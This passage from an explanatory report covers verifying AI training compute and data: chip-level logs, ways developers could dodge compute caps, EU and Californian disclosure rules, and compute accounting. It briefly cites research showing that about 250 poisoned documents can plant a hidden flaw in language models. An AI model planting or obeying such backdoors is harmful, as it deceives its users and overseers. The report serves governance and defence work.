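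Restarts make the log longer because each one creates a new session. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every chip had started a new session after each interruption, the log would have grown to more than seven million entries, or about 210 megabytes. Restarting only the failed server would have added a few thousand entries at most.

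Petrie and Aarne suggest letting intermediate machines summarise the counts from a group of chips. If each rack of 72 chips appeared as a single source, the log for a million chips would shrink to about 390 kilobytes. The chips in a rack would then have to share one entry everywhere, because a chip that was also listed separately would be counted twice.

Even the longest of these logs is small compared with a full record of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every program a chip runs would take about 10 kilobytes per second. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte per second, and each guarantee processor would soon run out of space if it had to keep a copy.

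### Earlier work hidden in outside data

Chips also take in data that did not come from another monitored chip, such as text from the internet or questions from customers. This data has no log, so it is an obvious place to hide earlier work. A developer could save a model that had already used 10^26 FLOP, throw away the certificate, and load the weights into a new session, labeling them as training data. The count would restart from zero. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

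One answer is to require an audited explanation. The Interlock logs the amount of incoming data and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor who has inspected the data signs a statement containing its hash, and the verifier checks that the two hashes match. Petrie and Aarne imagine the auditor checking that people produced the data, perhaps by examining random samples and tracing their sources.

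Sampling would probably catch a crude attempt to hide a model's weights in the training data. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is 1.3% of the 62 terabytes in a training set of 15.6 trillion tokens at about four bytes a token. An auditor who checked 500 random pieces of equal size would have a 99.9% chance of finding some of the weights, which look nothing like text. Text written by another model is much harder to recognise, and it can pass on a large amount of earlier computation.

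#### Delays

The second answer is to impose a waiting period on outside data. An auditor would only have to confirm that they saw the data's hash a certain time ago, without inspecting anything. The developer could also post the hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to change.

Petrie and Aarne consider a case in which chips stop at 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be three months old. A developer who wants 10^27 could train up to the cap, save the weights, wait three months, and load them as outside data for the next stage. They estimate this would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months. Ten stages have only nine waits between them, which total 27 months, but the computing adds to that. With 100,000 H100s working at the rate used in earlier examples, each stage would take 26 days and the whole project almost three years.

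At Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, the compute needed for a given performance would fall about tenfold in 27 months. A new run within the cap could by then match what 10^27 FLOP would have achieved at the start. Developers who had been saving and reloading could also use the better methods in the later stages, so the delay would reduce their advantage but not remove it. Their chips could work on other models during each wait.

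A developer could also split the work between two clusters running at the same time and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of even a few seconds might slow this enough to matter, and the Interlock could impose it by holding the data in a buffer. This now looks too optimistic. Chips ordinarily share results after every training step, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* concludes that groups of chips could probably work alone for 100 steps before sharing. If a step takes five seconds and each exchange adds a five-second wait, sharing after every step doubles the length of the run, while sharing after every 100 steps adds only 1%. To double the length of a run that shares every 100 steps, each wait would have to last more than eight minutes.

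This kind of training has already worked over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, the method trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model did as well on standard tests. The model is small by modern standards, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* cites research suggesting that such methods work better as models get larger. It also notes that they tolerate exchanges in which only some of the groups take part, so late data would do less damage than in the calculation above.

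If all the sites have Interlocks and declare their connections, none of this affects the count, because the log goes with each exchange, however rare the exchanges are. Delays matter only for clusters that are secretly linked.

#### Limits on unexplained data

An audit or an eight-minute wait is impractical when a customer has just typed a question, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation or a long delay. They would record the amounts so that the total can't build up unnoticed.

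This may defend against secretly linked clusters better than a short delay would. For a model with 12 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit updates is 24 gigabytes, so a thousand exchanges would bring in 24 terabytes. Even if the developer compressed the updates a hundredfold, they would still total 240 gigabytes. A service that received a million 6-kilobyte questions a day would take 40 days to receive that much data.

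So a limit could work for a cluster that only trains, but would be much looser for one that also serves customers. The limit also applies to bytes, which are a poor guide to the computation used to produce them. A billion tokens of a strong model's best answers take only about 4 gigabytes, yet could be valuable training material.

### When the total is too high

The log counts everything that could have affected a result, which is often more than what did affect it. If a chip handles customer requests for a week and then trains a model for an hour, the log counts the whole week's work toward the training result unless the operator restarts the chip in between.

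One small message can also combine two totals. Suppose two separate models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a chip from the first run sends a short file to a chip in the second, the second run's log adds the first run's entire count, and its total becomes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put the second model above the European threshold even if the file contained nothing useful. To avoid this, developers would have to keep their projects strictly apart.

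Distillation causes a larger mismatch with the European rules. In the earlier example, the European count was 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the log would also include the parent model's 2 × 10^25, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. A verifier could subtract the parent's sessions if the chips did no other work during them, but would need the developer's records to identify those sessions. The larger figure may be more useful to someone concerned with the model's capability than with legal compliance.

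A smaller excess comes from sending data in a stream. The chip may keep working after the log is sent, and that work could affect the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for this work to the count in advance and stopping the stream if the chip uses it up. Data arriving in the meantime would wait in the Interlock. Receivers keep the highest count for each session instead of adding the counts together, so the allowances don't accumulate from message to message. If each of 10,000 H100s had an allowance of one second's work, the total would be too high by 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is negligible in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

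### Operations that the log misses

The count can miss a chip's work if the chip never sends anything afterwards. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. Suppose 100 chips each write a sample, score it themselves, and send it on only if it is good. If ten samples pass, the log of the resulting dataset includes the work of only ten chips, although all 100 would count under the European guidelines. If the chips instead send every sample to another chip for scoring, that chip's log includes the work of all 100, and so does the log attached to anything it sends later. A developer can therefore change the count by choosing where the scoring takes place. Requiring every chip assigned to the job to send its log before shutting down, even if it has no result to send, would probably prevent this.

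Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from many chips. Petrie and Aarne propose making each of these switches a member of the system, with the same protections as a chip. Otherwise, a switch could not decrypt the data, and nobody would have a reliable log for its output.

To save effort, each chip in Petrie and Aarne's design encrypts its messages with one key that all its recipients share, so anyone who extracted the keys from one recipient could forge messages from every chip that sends to it. A forged log with low counts could introduce data from a large hidden computation with hardly any count attached, though it wouldn't lower the totals that other chips already held, since they keep the higher number. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key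 that it does not share.

### Errors in each chip's own count

Petrie and Aarne assume that each Interlock can keep an up-to-date count of its own chip's operations. They suggest getting the count from performance counters, an examination of the program code, or an estimate based on power use. Merging the logs doesn't correct errors in these counts. The errors also may not cancel out across thousands of chips, because the chips in a run mostly execute the same program, so their counts are likely to be off in the same direction.

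*FLOP Around and Find Out* tests the last of these options, power, on two linked NVIDIA V100s, a chip from 2017. The experimenter ran small imitation training jobs in 88 configurations, used two thirds of them to calibrate an estimator of the number of operations, and tested it on the rest. Over 200 random splits, a simple formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the two chips to the formula raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network had a median error of 10.4%.

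The experimenter then tried to make the estimator undercount by designing jobs that looked smaller than they were. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. If the count on every chip were 41% too low, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would be recorded as 9.4 × 10^25 and stay under a cap of 10^26. The estimator had not been calibrated on such jobs, so a better one might be more accurate. But a determined developer would also have more time to look for tricks than the experimenter, who worked alone on both the estimator and the attacks.

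The experiment did not have to deal with double counting because both chips ran identical work. The experimenter got the true total by counting one chip's operations and doubling the result. This method works only if someone already knows which chips belong to the run and that they all did the same work.

### What exists so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built the multi-chip procedure. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions of such mechanisms rough sketches. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and counting the operations behind an output is one of the easier checks it includes. They allow about four person-years for the basic checks. But these checks depend on a trustworthy guarantee processor and a reliable record of what each chip did, which they expect to take much longer.

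Merging the logs is easy, since databases have used grow-only counters for years. It is harder to make sure that no data can get into or out of a chip without passing through the Interlock. Ansari cites an estimate that, once chipmakers have developed suitable hardware, it will take four more years to become widespread enough. Until then, results from older chips would arrive without logs, and the system would have to treat them as outside data.

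Programmers who only want to limit their own runs can use a simpler tool. *galilai-group's Source code for stable_pretraining.utils.flops* wraps the operation counter in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and stops the program with an error when it exceeds a set FLOP limit. This is a cap in the same sense as Petrie and Aarne's, but anyone who can edit the program can raise the limit or delete the check.

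## Counting the data a run consumes

An odometer could also count data, because a training run takes in tokens one batch after another. The total would depend heavily on how the counter treated repeats. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. A counter that recorded tokens as the run used them would read about 10 trillion.

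Compute estimates should use the larger number, because the chips do the same arithmetic on a token the 164th time as the first. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10 trillion tokens come to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold that helps to identify general-purpose models in Europe. Using 61 billion tokens instead would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

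The size of the dataset is a better guide to how much the model could have learned than the total number of tokens processed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as the same amount of new text, but further passes added less and less. So 164 passes over 61 billion tokens probably teach a model far less than 10 trillion different tokens would. Neither number gives any information about the content, which could be novels, computer code or another model's answers.

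### Tokens, pictures and hours

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts the text into pieces. A tokeniser that averages four bytes per token turns 36 terabytes of text into 9 trillion tokens, while one that averages three bytes turns it into 12 trillion. A tokeniser built mainly for English tends to cut other languages into smaller pieces, so a page of Greek may produce more tokens than its English translation.

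Images are harder to count consistently than text. Many models cut an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treat each square as a token. A photograph 224 pixels on a side then makes 196 tokens, but the same photograph at 448 pixels on a side makes 784. For video, the count also depends on how many frames the developer keeps. At one 224-pixel-square frame a second, an hour of video makes about 706,000 tokens. If the developer uses only a transcript of the speech, the same hour might make 12,000.

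OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a million hours each of audio and video, and says the model received both partly as transcripts or other text. Although hours are a reasonable measure of how much recorded material OpenAI drew on, they are therefore a poor measure of how much data the chips processed.

### Data that the run creates

In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the data during the run. For example, a developer might start with a million problems of 200 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in total. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it writes 160 billion tokens. If the developer then trains on only the best two attempts at each problem, 20 billion of those tokens are used to update the parameters.

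A developer can state the size of the problem set before training, but only a counter that runs during training can measure how much data the model generates from it. Attempts often get longer as the model learns to work through problems in more steps. If their average length doubled, the same million problems would produce 320 billion tokens instead of 160 billion.

### Where a counter could sit

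The most convenient place to count data is the data loader, the software that reads examples from storage, groups them into batches and sends them to the chips. It can access file names and document boundaries, so it can count passes over the data and separate one source from another. However, the developer owns the loader and can edit it.

A loader's total can also be too high by accident. After a failure, the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the batches that came after it. If each of the 466 interruptions in Llama 3's 54-day run had forced it to repeat ten minutes of work, the loader's total would have been about 6% higher than the number of tokens the finished model learned from.

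A guarantee processor could instead count the traffic into its chip, and the developer would find that count harder to edit. But training text is a tiny part of this traffic. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each are 40 terabytes, or 4 gigabytes for each of 10,000 chips over the whole run, and a chip can exchange that much with other chips in a few training steps. The guarantee processor would have to distinguish the training text from the data that chips send each other.

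A counter of incoming text would also miss repeated passes if the chips kept the data. The 61 billion tokens in the Commission's example take up 244 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a few servers could load the dataset once and go through it 164 times without receiving any more text. The counter would overcount if a large model were split over several chips and each chip received its own copy of the text. The table shows what different counters would read for the same run.

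| What the counter measures | Reading |
|---|---|
| Files in the developer's storage | 61 billion tokens |
| Tokens the data loader hands out | 10 trillion |
| Traffic into chips that keep the dataset in memory | 61 billion |
| Traffic into chips in groups of eight, each with its own copy of every batch | 80 trillion |

#### Receipts for data

Receipts could distinguish the number of tokens a run processes from the size of its dataset. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the Interlock already logs the amount and hash of any data from outside. If it logged a hash for each document, a repeated document would produce a hash already in the log. Adding up the tokens across all uses would give the total processed, and counting the tokens in each distinct document once would give the size of the dataset.

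Suppose one chip reads document A (500 tokens) and document B (300), and another reads B and document C (200). The chips have processed 1,300 tokens. Adding up each chip's distinct tokens also gives 1,300, because B counts twice. Merging the two lists of hashes first gives the correct count of 1,000 distinct tokens.

Hashing whole batches wouldn't detect repeated data, because developers usually shuffle the documents before each pass. Every batch would then have a new hash, and 164 passes would look like 164 different datasets. Hashing individual documents has a milder form of the same problem, since changing one comma makes an old document look new.

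At 1,000 tokens per document, a list of 32-byte hashes for the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 500 gigabytes. A standard solution is to hash the hashes in pairs and repeat until a single hash remains, which the developer publishes or signs. To prove later that a particular document was on the list, the developer needs to show only 34 other hashes, about a kilobyte of data.

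### What an upper limit on quantity proves

If a sealed counter shows that a run processed at most 10 trillion tokens, the run can't have included a full pass through a 15-trillion-token dataset. If the number of parameters is also known, the token limit gives an approximate limit on compute. A token certificate could state only the limit and keep the exact count secret, like the compute certificate that Petrie and colleagues propose.

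A limit on the total does little to show whether a particular work was in the data. A long book is perhaps 130,000 tokens. A counter accurate to 0.1% would be excellent by the standards of the other counters, but over 10 trillion tokens it could still be off by 10 billion, or about 77,000 such books. Legality also doesn't depend on anything a counter could measure, since an identical copy of a novel may be lawful training data for a developer with a licence but not for one without.

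Small amounts of data can also do a lot of harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden flaw in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every model size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

### Europe's size bands

European law already requires developers to disclose roughly how much data they used. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, in which the developer ticks one of three bands for each type of data:

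| Type of data | Bottom band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio, video (each) | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

Dataset size is measured after pre-processing and before training, so repeated passes over the data don't seem to count. The model with 61 billion tokens would therefore be in the middle band. A counter at the point of use would put it just inside the top band, because 164 passes over 61 billion tokens come to 10.004 trillion.

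Developers may leave out "dynamic datasets", which probably covers much of the data created in reinforcement learning. They must disclose whether they made synthetic data and which models they used, but they don't have to disclose how much they made. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models as sources, but gives no amounts.

The European Commission made the bands very broad to protect trade secrets. The top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom. OpenAI ticked the top band for all four types of data. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the middle band for images in its Apertus 1.5 models, so the true number of images could be 2 million or 900 million. Maynard compared published summaries and found that they clearly show which models were trained only on text and which on several types of data, but that the size bands are much less informative.

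Size also determines how much a developer has to reveal about public datasets. The form requires developers to name each large one, defined as more than 3% of all the public datasets of its type used in training. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed, although it would be nearly five times the size of the whole dataset in the Commission's example.

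The form requires more detail about websites. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. OpenAI's summary describes kinds of sites, such as patent collections and government resources, but does not name any of the domains its own crawler visited.

#### Compliance so far

The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, but few developers complied at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the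 Commission questioned more than 30 AI companies about copyright. It contacted companies that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

Many more summaries now exist. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. The lab grades each summary on how transparent it is and how useful it would be to people whose work or personal data may be in the training set. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and those from most other large developers did about as badly. Small developers such as the French company Pleias got the top grades.

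A form could receive good grades and still contain false figures. The AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The form does not require an instrument reading, so the reported size ranges depend on the developer's own count.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that it covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and requires a high-level summary with 12 categories of information. One category is the number of data points, which developers may give as a general range. For dynamic datasets they must give an estimate, whereas the European form lets them leave such datasets out. The law does not seem to specify whether a data point is a token, a document or a picture,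 so two developers could report numbers for the same dataset that differ by a factor of a thousand.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures as broad and general, with no details of specific datasets. xAI sued to overturn the California law in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force.

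### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) had already proposed a way to check such claims, called a proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order the model saw it, the training code, and copies of the model saved during training. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so that it can't try many orders and pick one with a hidden effect.

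One of their tests relies on the fact that a model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen yet. This advantage fades as training continues, so the verifier can check whether a saved copy of the model does unusually well on the batches listed just before it was saved. If the developer listed a batch but never used it, the advantage should be missing. In experiments, their methods together caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning, an earlier idea.

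It is harder to catch data that the developer used but did not list, because the verifier has no text to test. A small amount of hidden data might change the model too little to be noticed. The method also requires the developer to hand over the training data and the saved models, which companies guard closely.

Testing only the finished model would avoid that, but it works badly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods for telling whether a model had trained on a given text. In most cases the methods did little better than guessing, partly because large models often see each text only about once. Other researchers have since worked on cryptographic proofs that cover the whole run.

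### Privacy odometers

Computer scientists already use the word "odometer" for a counter attached to data, but it tracks privacy loss rather than quantity. The term is used in differential privacy, which adds random noise to calculations so that the results reveal little about any one person. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much they reveal. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 when ε = 0.05.

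Each further use of the same records reveals a little more. The simplest rule is to add up the values of ε. If a developer trains on a set of medical records and each pass has an ε of 0.05, then 164 passes add up to 8.2, and the factor rises to about 3,600, which is hardly any protection. A more careful calculation, which accounts for the losses partly cancelling, gives about 3.8 for the same 164 passes, a factor of 44, but it allows a small probability, here one in a million, that the loss is greater.

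The standard version of that calculation requires the analyst to fix the number of uses and the ε of each one beforehand, but in practice people look at a result and then decide what to do next. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan, 2016) describes an odometer that gives a running limit on the total loss. The limit is valid whenever somebody reads it, even if the analyst chose each step based on earlier results. Simple addition still works in this setting. If an analyst uses an ε of 0.1 on each of three questions and then decides to use 0.5 on a fourth, the reading goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The tighter calculation has to give a somewhat larger limit than it would if the steps were fixed beforehand.

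Their paper also defines a privacy filter, which stops the analysis before its privacy loss exceeds a preset total, much like a compute cap. Whitehouse, Ramdas, Rogers and Wu showed in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) that a filter can bound privacy loss as tightly as the standard calculation, and that an odometer valid at every moment gives only a slightly looser bound. Feldman and Zrnic (2021), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, track each person's privacy loss separately, so that someone whose record has had little effect on the results can stay in the data longer.

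A privacy odometer can't replace a count of tokens, because one pass with little noise may add more to the reading than a hundred passes with a lot. It also depends more on trusted software than a count of operations does, because no event on the chip corresponds to a loss of privacy. The value of ε comes from a mathematical argument about the program, and it holds only if the program really adds the noise. A developer could record 0.05 for each pass and add no noise, or copy the records and train on them somewhere else, and the reading would be the same. A developer could also get ε wrong by mistake. Mironov showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012) that a common way of generating the noise could reveal the exact values it was supposed to hide, because of how computers round numbers.

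## Checking the count against outside records

Some car sellers wind back odometers because a lower reading raises the price, and they can do it because they have had the car to themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that more than 450,000 vehicles are sold with false readings in the United States each year, costing buyers over $1 billion. In 2018, the European Parliament cited studies estimating that 5% to 12% of used cars sold within a European country, and 30% to 50% of those sold across a border, had altered odometers. These figures are rough because nobody can count successful frauds directly.

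A car sold abroad keeps its odometer, but its service history often doesn't go with it. The missing history probably explains much of the gap between the two European figures, though dishonest dealers may also have other reasons to prefer cross-border sales.

### Garage records and lorry tachographs

Since December 2006, Belgian garages, tyre fitters and inspection centres have had to send a car's odometer reading to an organisation called Car-Pass whenever they work on the car. Anyone selling a used car must give the buyer a certificate that lists the readings and their dates. The European Parliament concluded in 2018 that this scheme and a similar one in the Netherlands had nearly eradicated odometer fraud in both countries.

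Suppose a garage records 30,000 km on a car's odometer after its first year, 60,000 after the second and 90,000 after the third, and the owner decides to sell at 110,000. The owner can hide up to 20,000 km by winding the odometer back, because any reading below 90,000 would contradict the last record. The records limit the fraud to the distance driven since the last visit, though they don't make the odometer more accurate or harder to alter. An owner who wound it back a little before every service could hide more, but would have to start years before the sale.

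Better odometers seem to have done less than outside records to reduce fraud. Carmakers replaced mechanical odometers with electronic ones, but fraud continued because people could buy tools that rewrote the stored number. EU rules adopted in 2017 require carmakers to protect the reading against reprogramming, but they don't protect older cars already on the road. Still, Belgium introduced the records, the certificate and the legal penalties together, which makes it hard to compare the effect of the records alone with that of better odometers.

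Lorries are a counterexample because a garage visit every few months would not reveal whether a driver had rested on a particular night. A tachograph records a lorry's speed, distance and driving time so that inspectors can enforce rest breaks. Some drivers put a magnet next to the gearbox sensor, which made the tachograph record a moving lorry as parked. Regulators therefore improved the tachograph. Since 2012 new tachographs have had to compare the gearbox sensor with a second source of motion data. Those in lorries registered since June 2019 also record the satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. If the sensor shows a parked lorry but two satellite positions are 200 km apart, an inspector knows that either the sensor data or the satellite data is wrong.

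So adding a second, independent measurement seems to matter more than building a better counter, and that measurement can be in a database or in the same box as the counter. Like a haulage company, an AI developer keeps its machines between inspections and has no equivalent of a neighbourhood garage that routinely records the reading.

### Subtracting the declared uses

For AI chips, one outside reference is the capacity of the chips themselves. A chip can do only so much work in a month, whatever its owner reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build on this in a method called compute accounting:

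unaccounted compute = all the compute the developer could have used − declared uses that the verifier has checked

If the compute left after subtracting the declared uses is too small for a forbidden training run, the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips did with it. This works only if the declared uses are real, which the verifier might establish by recording network traffic or repeating parts of the work. It also requires a complete list of the developer's chips.

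A developer could combine these weaknesses, for instance by doing half of a forbidden run in unexplained hours at a known site and half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each type of gap at half the overall limit.

AI chips are easier to account for than electricity, datasets or algorithms because they have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Electricity also needs large equipment, but factories and homes use it too. A dataset or an algorithm fits on a few disks, so an inspector would have to search much more intrusively to be sure of finding it.

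The difficult part is deciding how much of the capacity a declared use explains. Take a data centre whose 10,000 H100s have been active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, and the verifier has confirmed that the run took place. In the simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier assumes that the developer used its chips efficiently:

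chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the declared run accounts for 5.6 million hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a second run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But if an honest developer's chips achieved only 40%, the declared run took 7.0 million hours, which leaves only 0.2 million unexplained. The opposite mistake is worse for the verifier. If it assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer can hide 1.4 million hours of other training, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

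Baker and colleagues therefore want the assumed utilisation to be high, but no higher than a good engineering team could achieve. To avoid accusing developers who are merely inefficient, they suggest the verifier could help those developers reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since the developers would save money. This help would transfer technology, which rival governments may not want to do.

#### Counting operations or recognising programs

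Another method uses sensors outside the chips to estimate how many operations they performed, and compares this figure with the number the declared model needed. Recomputation complicates this method too, because a third more operations than declared could be either recomputation or a hidden run. An agreement could cap the ratio of performed to necessary operations. A cap of one would remove the ambiguity by banning recomputation, but Baker and colleagues note that this would make training considerably less efficient. The method works better for chips that serve customers, because they normally have nothing to recompute.

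Sensor measurements may also have several possible explanations, and a developer can exploit the ambiguity. Suppose that, judging by power use, one server could have done either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and another either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In reality it did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, which covers the declared work and leaves 100 units of each task secret. Baker and colleagues propose to credit developers only for efficient divisions of work, meaning those where doing more of one task would have required doing less of another.

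Their remaining method is to recognise programs by their physical signatures, such as the pattern of power use over time. The verifier counts the hours in which a chip's signature matches that of a checked program and treats the rest as unexplained. This could also complement the first method, because a developer who exceeded the assumed utilisation might produce an unfamiliar signature. But a developer might be able to compress a program into fewer hours while keeping its signature, and Baker and colleagues leave open how practical that would be.

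#### Unaccounted-for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors do a similar subtraction. For each plant and period, they add what arrived to the material present at the start, then subtract what left and what remains at the end. They call the result "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has some error. For the same reason, a small figure doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

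This makes large plants harder to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its books could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A fixed percentage error becomes more dangerous as the total grows, and AI companies' totals are growing quickly.

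Inspectors who doubt a figure for plutonium can weigh it again, but they can't remeasure last month's chip-hours. They can, however, count chips exactly, and because no chip can be active for more than 24 hours a day, that count sets an upper limit on chip-hours.

The verifier needs a way to respond to an unexplained remainder without accusing the developer. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask for clarification, then inspect the doubtful site or period more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. That would be very expensive, so the demand would be reasonable only if the verifier's margin of error were small.

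### Two estimates from the same developer

A European regulator could start with a much simpler check. Developers can estimate a model's training compute from their hardware or from the model's design, and Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both estimates and comparing them. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The limit is loose because honest estimates that rely on some guessed inputs can differ by a factor of two.

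Many suspicious cases would fall below that limit. If a developer's hardware records implied 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its model design implied 8 × 10^24, the two figures would be on opposite sides of the European threshold but differ by less than a factor of four. The regulator could still ask for the number of chips, hours, utilisation, parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues think the AI Act already gives it the power to do so.

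The larger problem is that both estimates come from the developer. A company that halved the chip-hours in one calculation and the number of tokens in the other would report two figures that agreed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The comparisons will catch mistakes and careless lies, and may be worth making because they take almost no effort.

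Erben and colleagues also suggest that the regulator make its own estimate of the compute from the energy used in training, which developers already have to document. At the rate in the earlier examples, H100s would use about 4.3 gigawatt-hours for 10^25 FLOP, not counting cooling and other equipment. The developer has less control over an electricity supplier's bill than over its own spreadsheet. But a company that had used 4.3 gigawatt-hours and declared 4 × 10^24 FLOP could blame the discrepancy on low utilisation, which might be the true explanation.

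Full records from every chip would be more convincing than averages, but harder to use. Erben and colleagues say that with 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and the list of working chips changes each time. They would instead let developers submit the average number of chips, average utilisation and total running time. These figures are easier for an honest company to prepare and for a regulator to read, but they omit detail that might reveal a false entry.

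### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record each customer's use for billing. These records are the closest equivalent in AI to a garage's records of a car's odometer readings. Erben and colleagues propose using them to check the type and amount of work.

The hardware can suggest the type of workload. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and keeps them for weeks, is probably training a large model. To get an upper limit on the amount of compute, the regulator can multiply the number of chips by their peak rate and the rental time. A customer who rented 4,000 H100s for 25 days can't have done more than 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so that rental alone could not have taken a model over the European threshold. With 8-bit numbers the limit would be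 1.7 × 10^25, and the regulator could not tell from the bill whether the model had crossed the threshold. Data on traffic within and between the chips would narrow the estimate.

Bills are good evidence only if the cloud company has no reason to help its customer. Google is both a cloud company and an AI developer, and others have close business ties with the developers they serve. Location is another obstacle. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and they therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to prove compliance. Honest developers might find this useful, but those with something to hide would presumably not ask.

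A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies. If a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used three clouds equally, each would see 4 × 10^24, and none would have a reason to report it. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting or modifying work to avoid regulation "compute structuring", and argue that cloud companies could probably detect it. To detect a run split among companies, somebody has to combine their records. That requires each company to find out who its large customers are and who owns them, because a developer could otherwise rent chips through three subsidiaries with different names.

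### Power meters and the chips' own readings

A developer that owns its data centre has no landlord's bill to check the count against. For this case, Baker and colleagues propose installing power meters there, in tamper-evident cases and under camera surveillance. A meter on each server's power supply would be enough to count active chip-hours, because a working chip draws far more power than an idle one.

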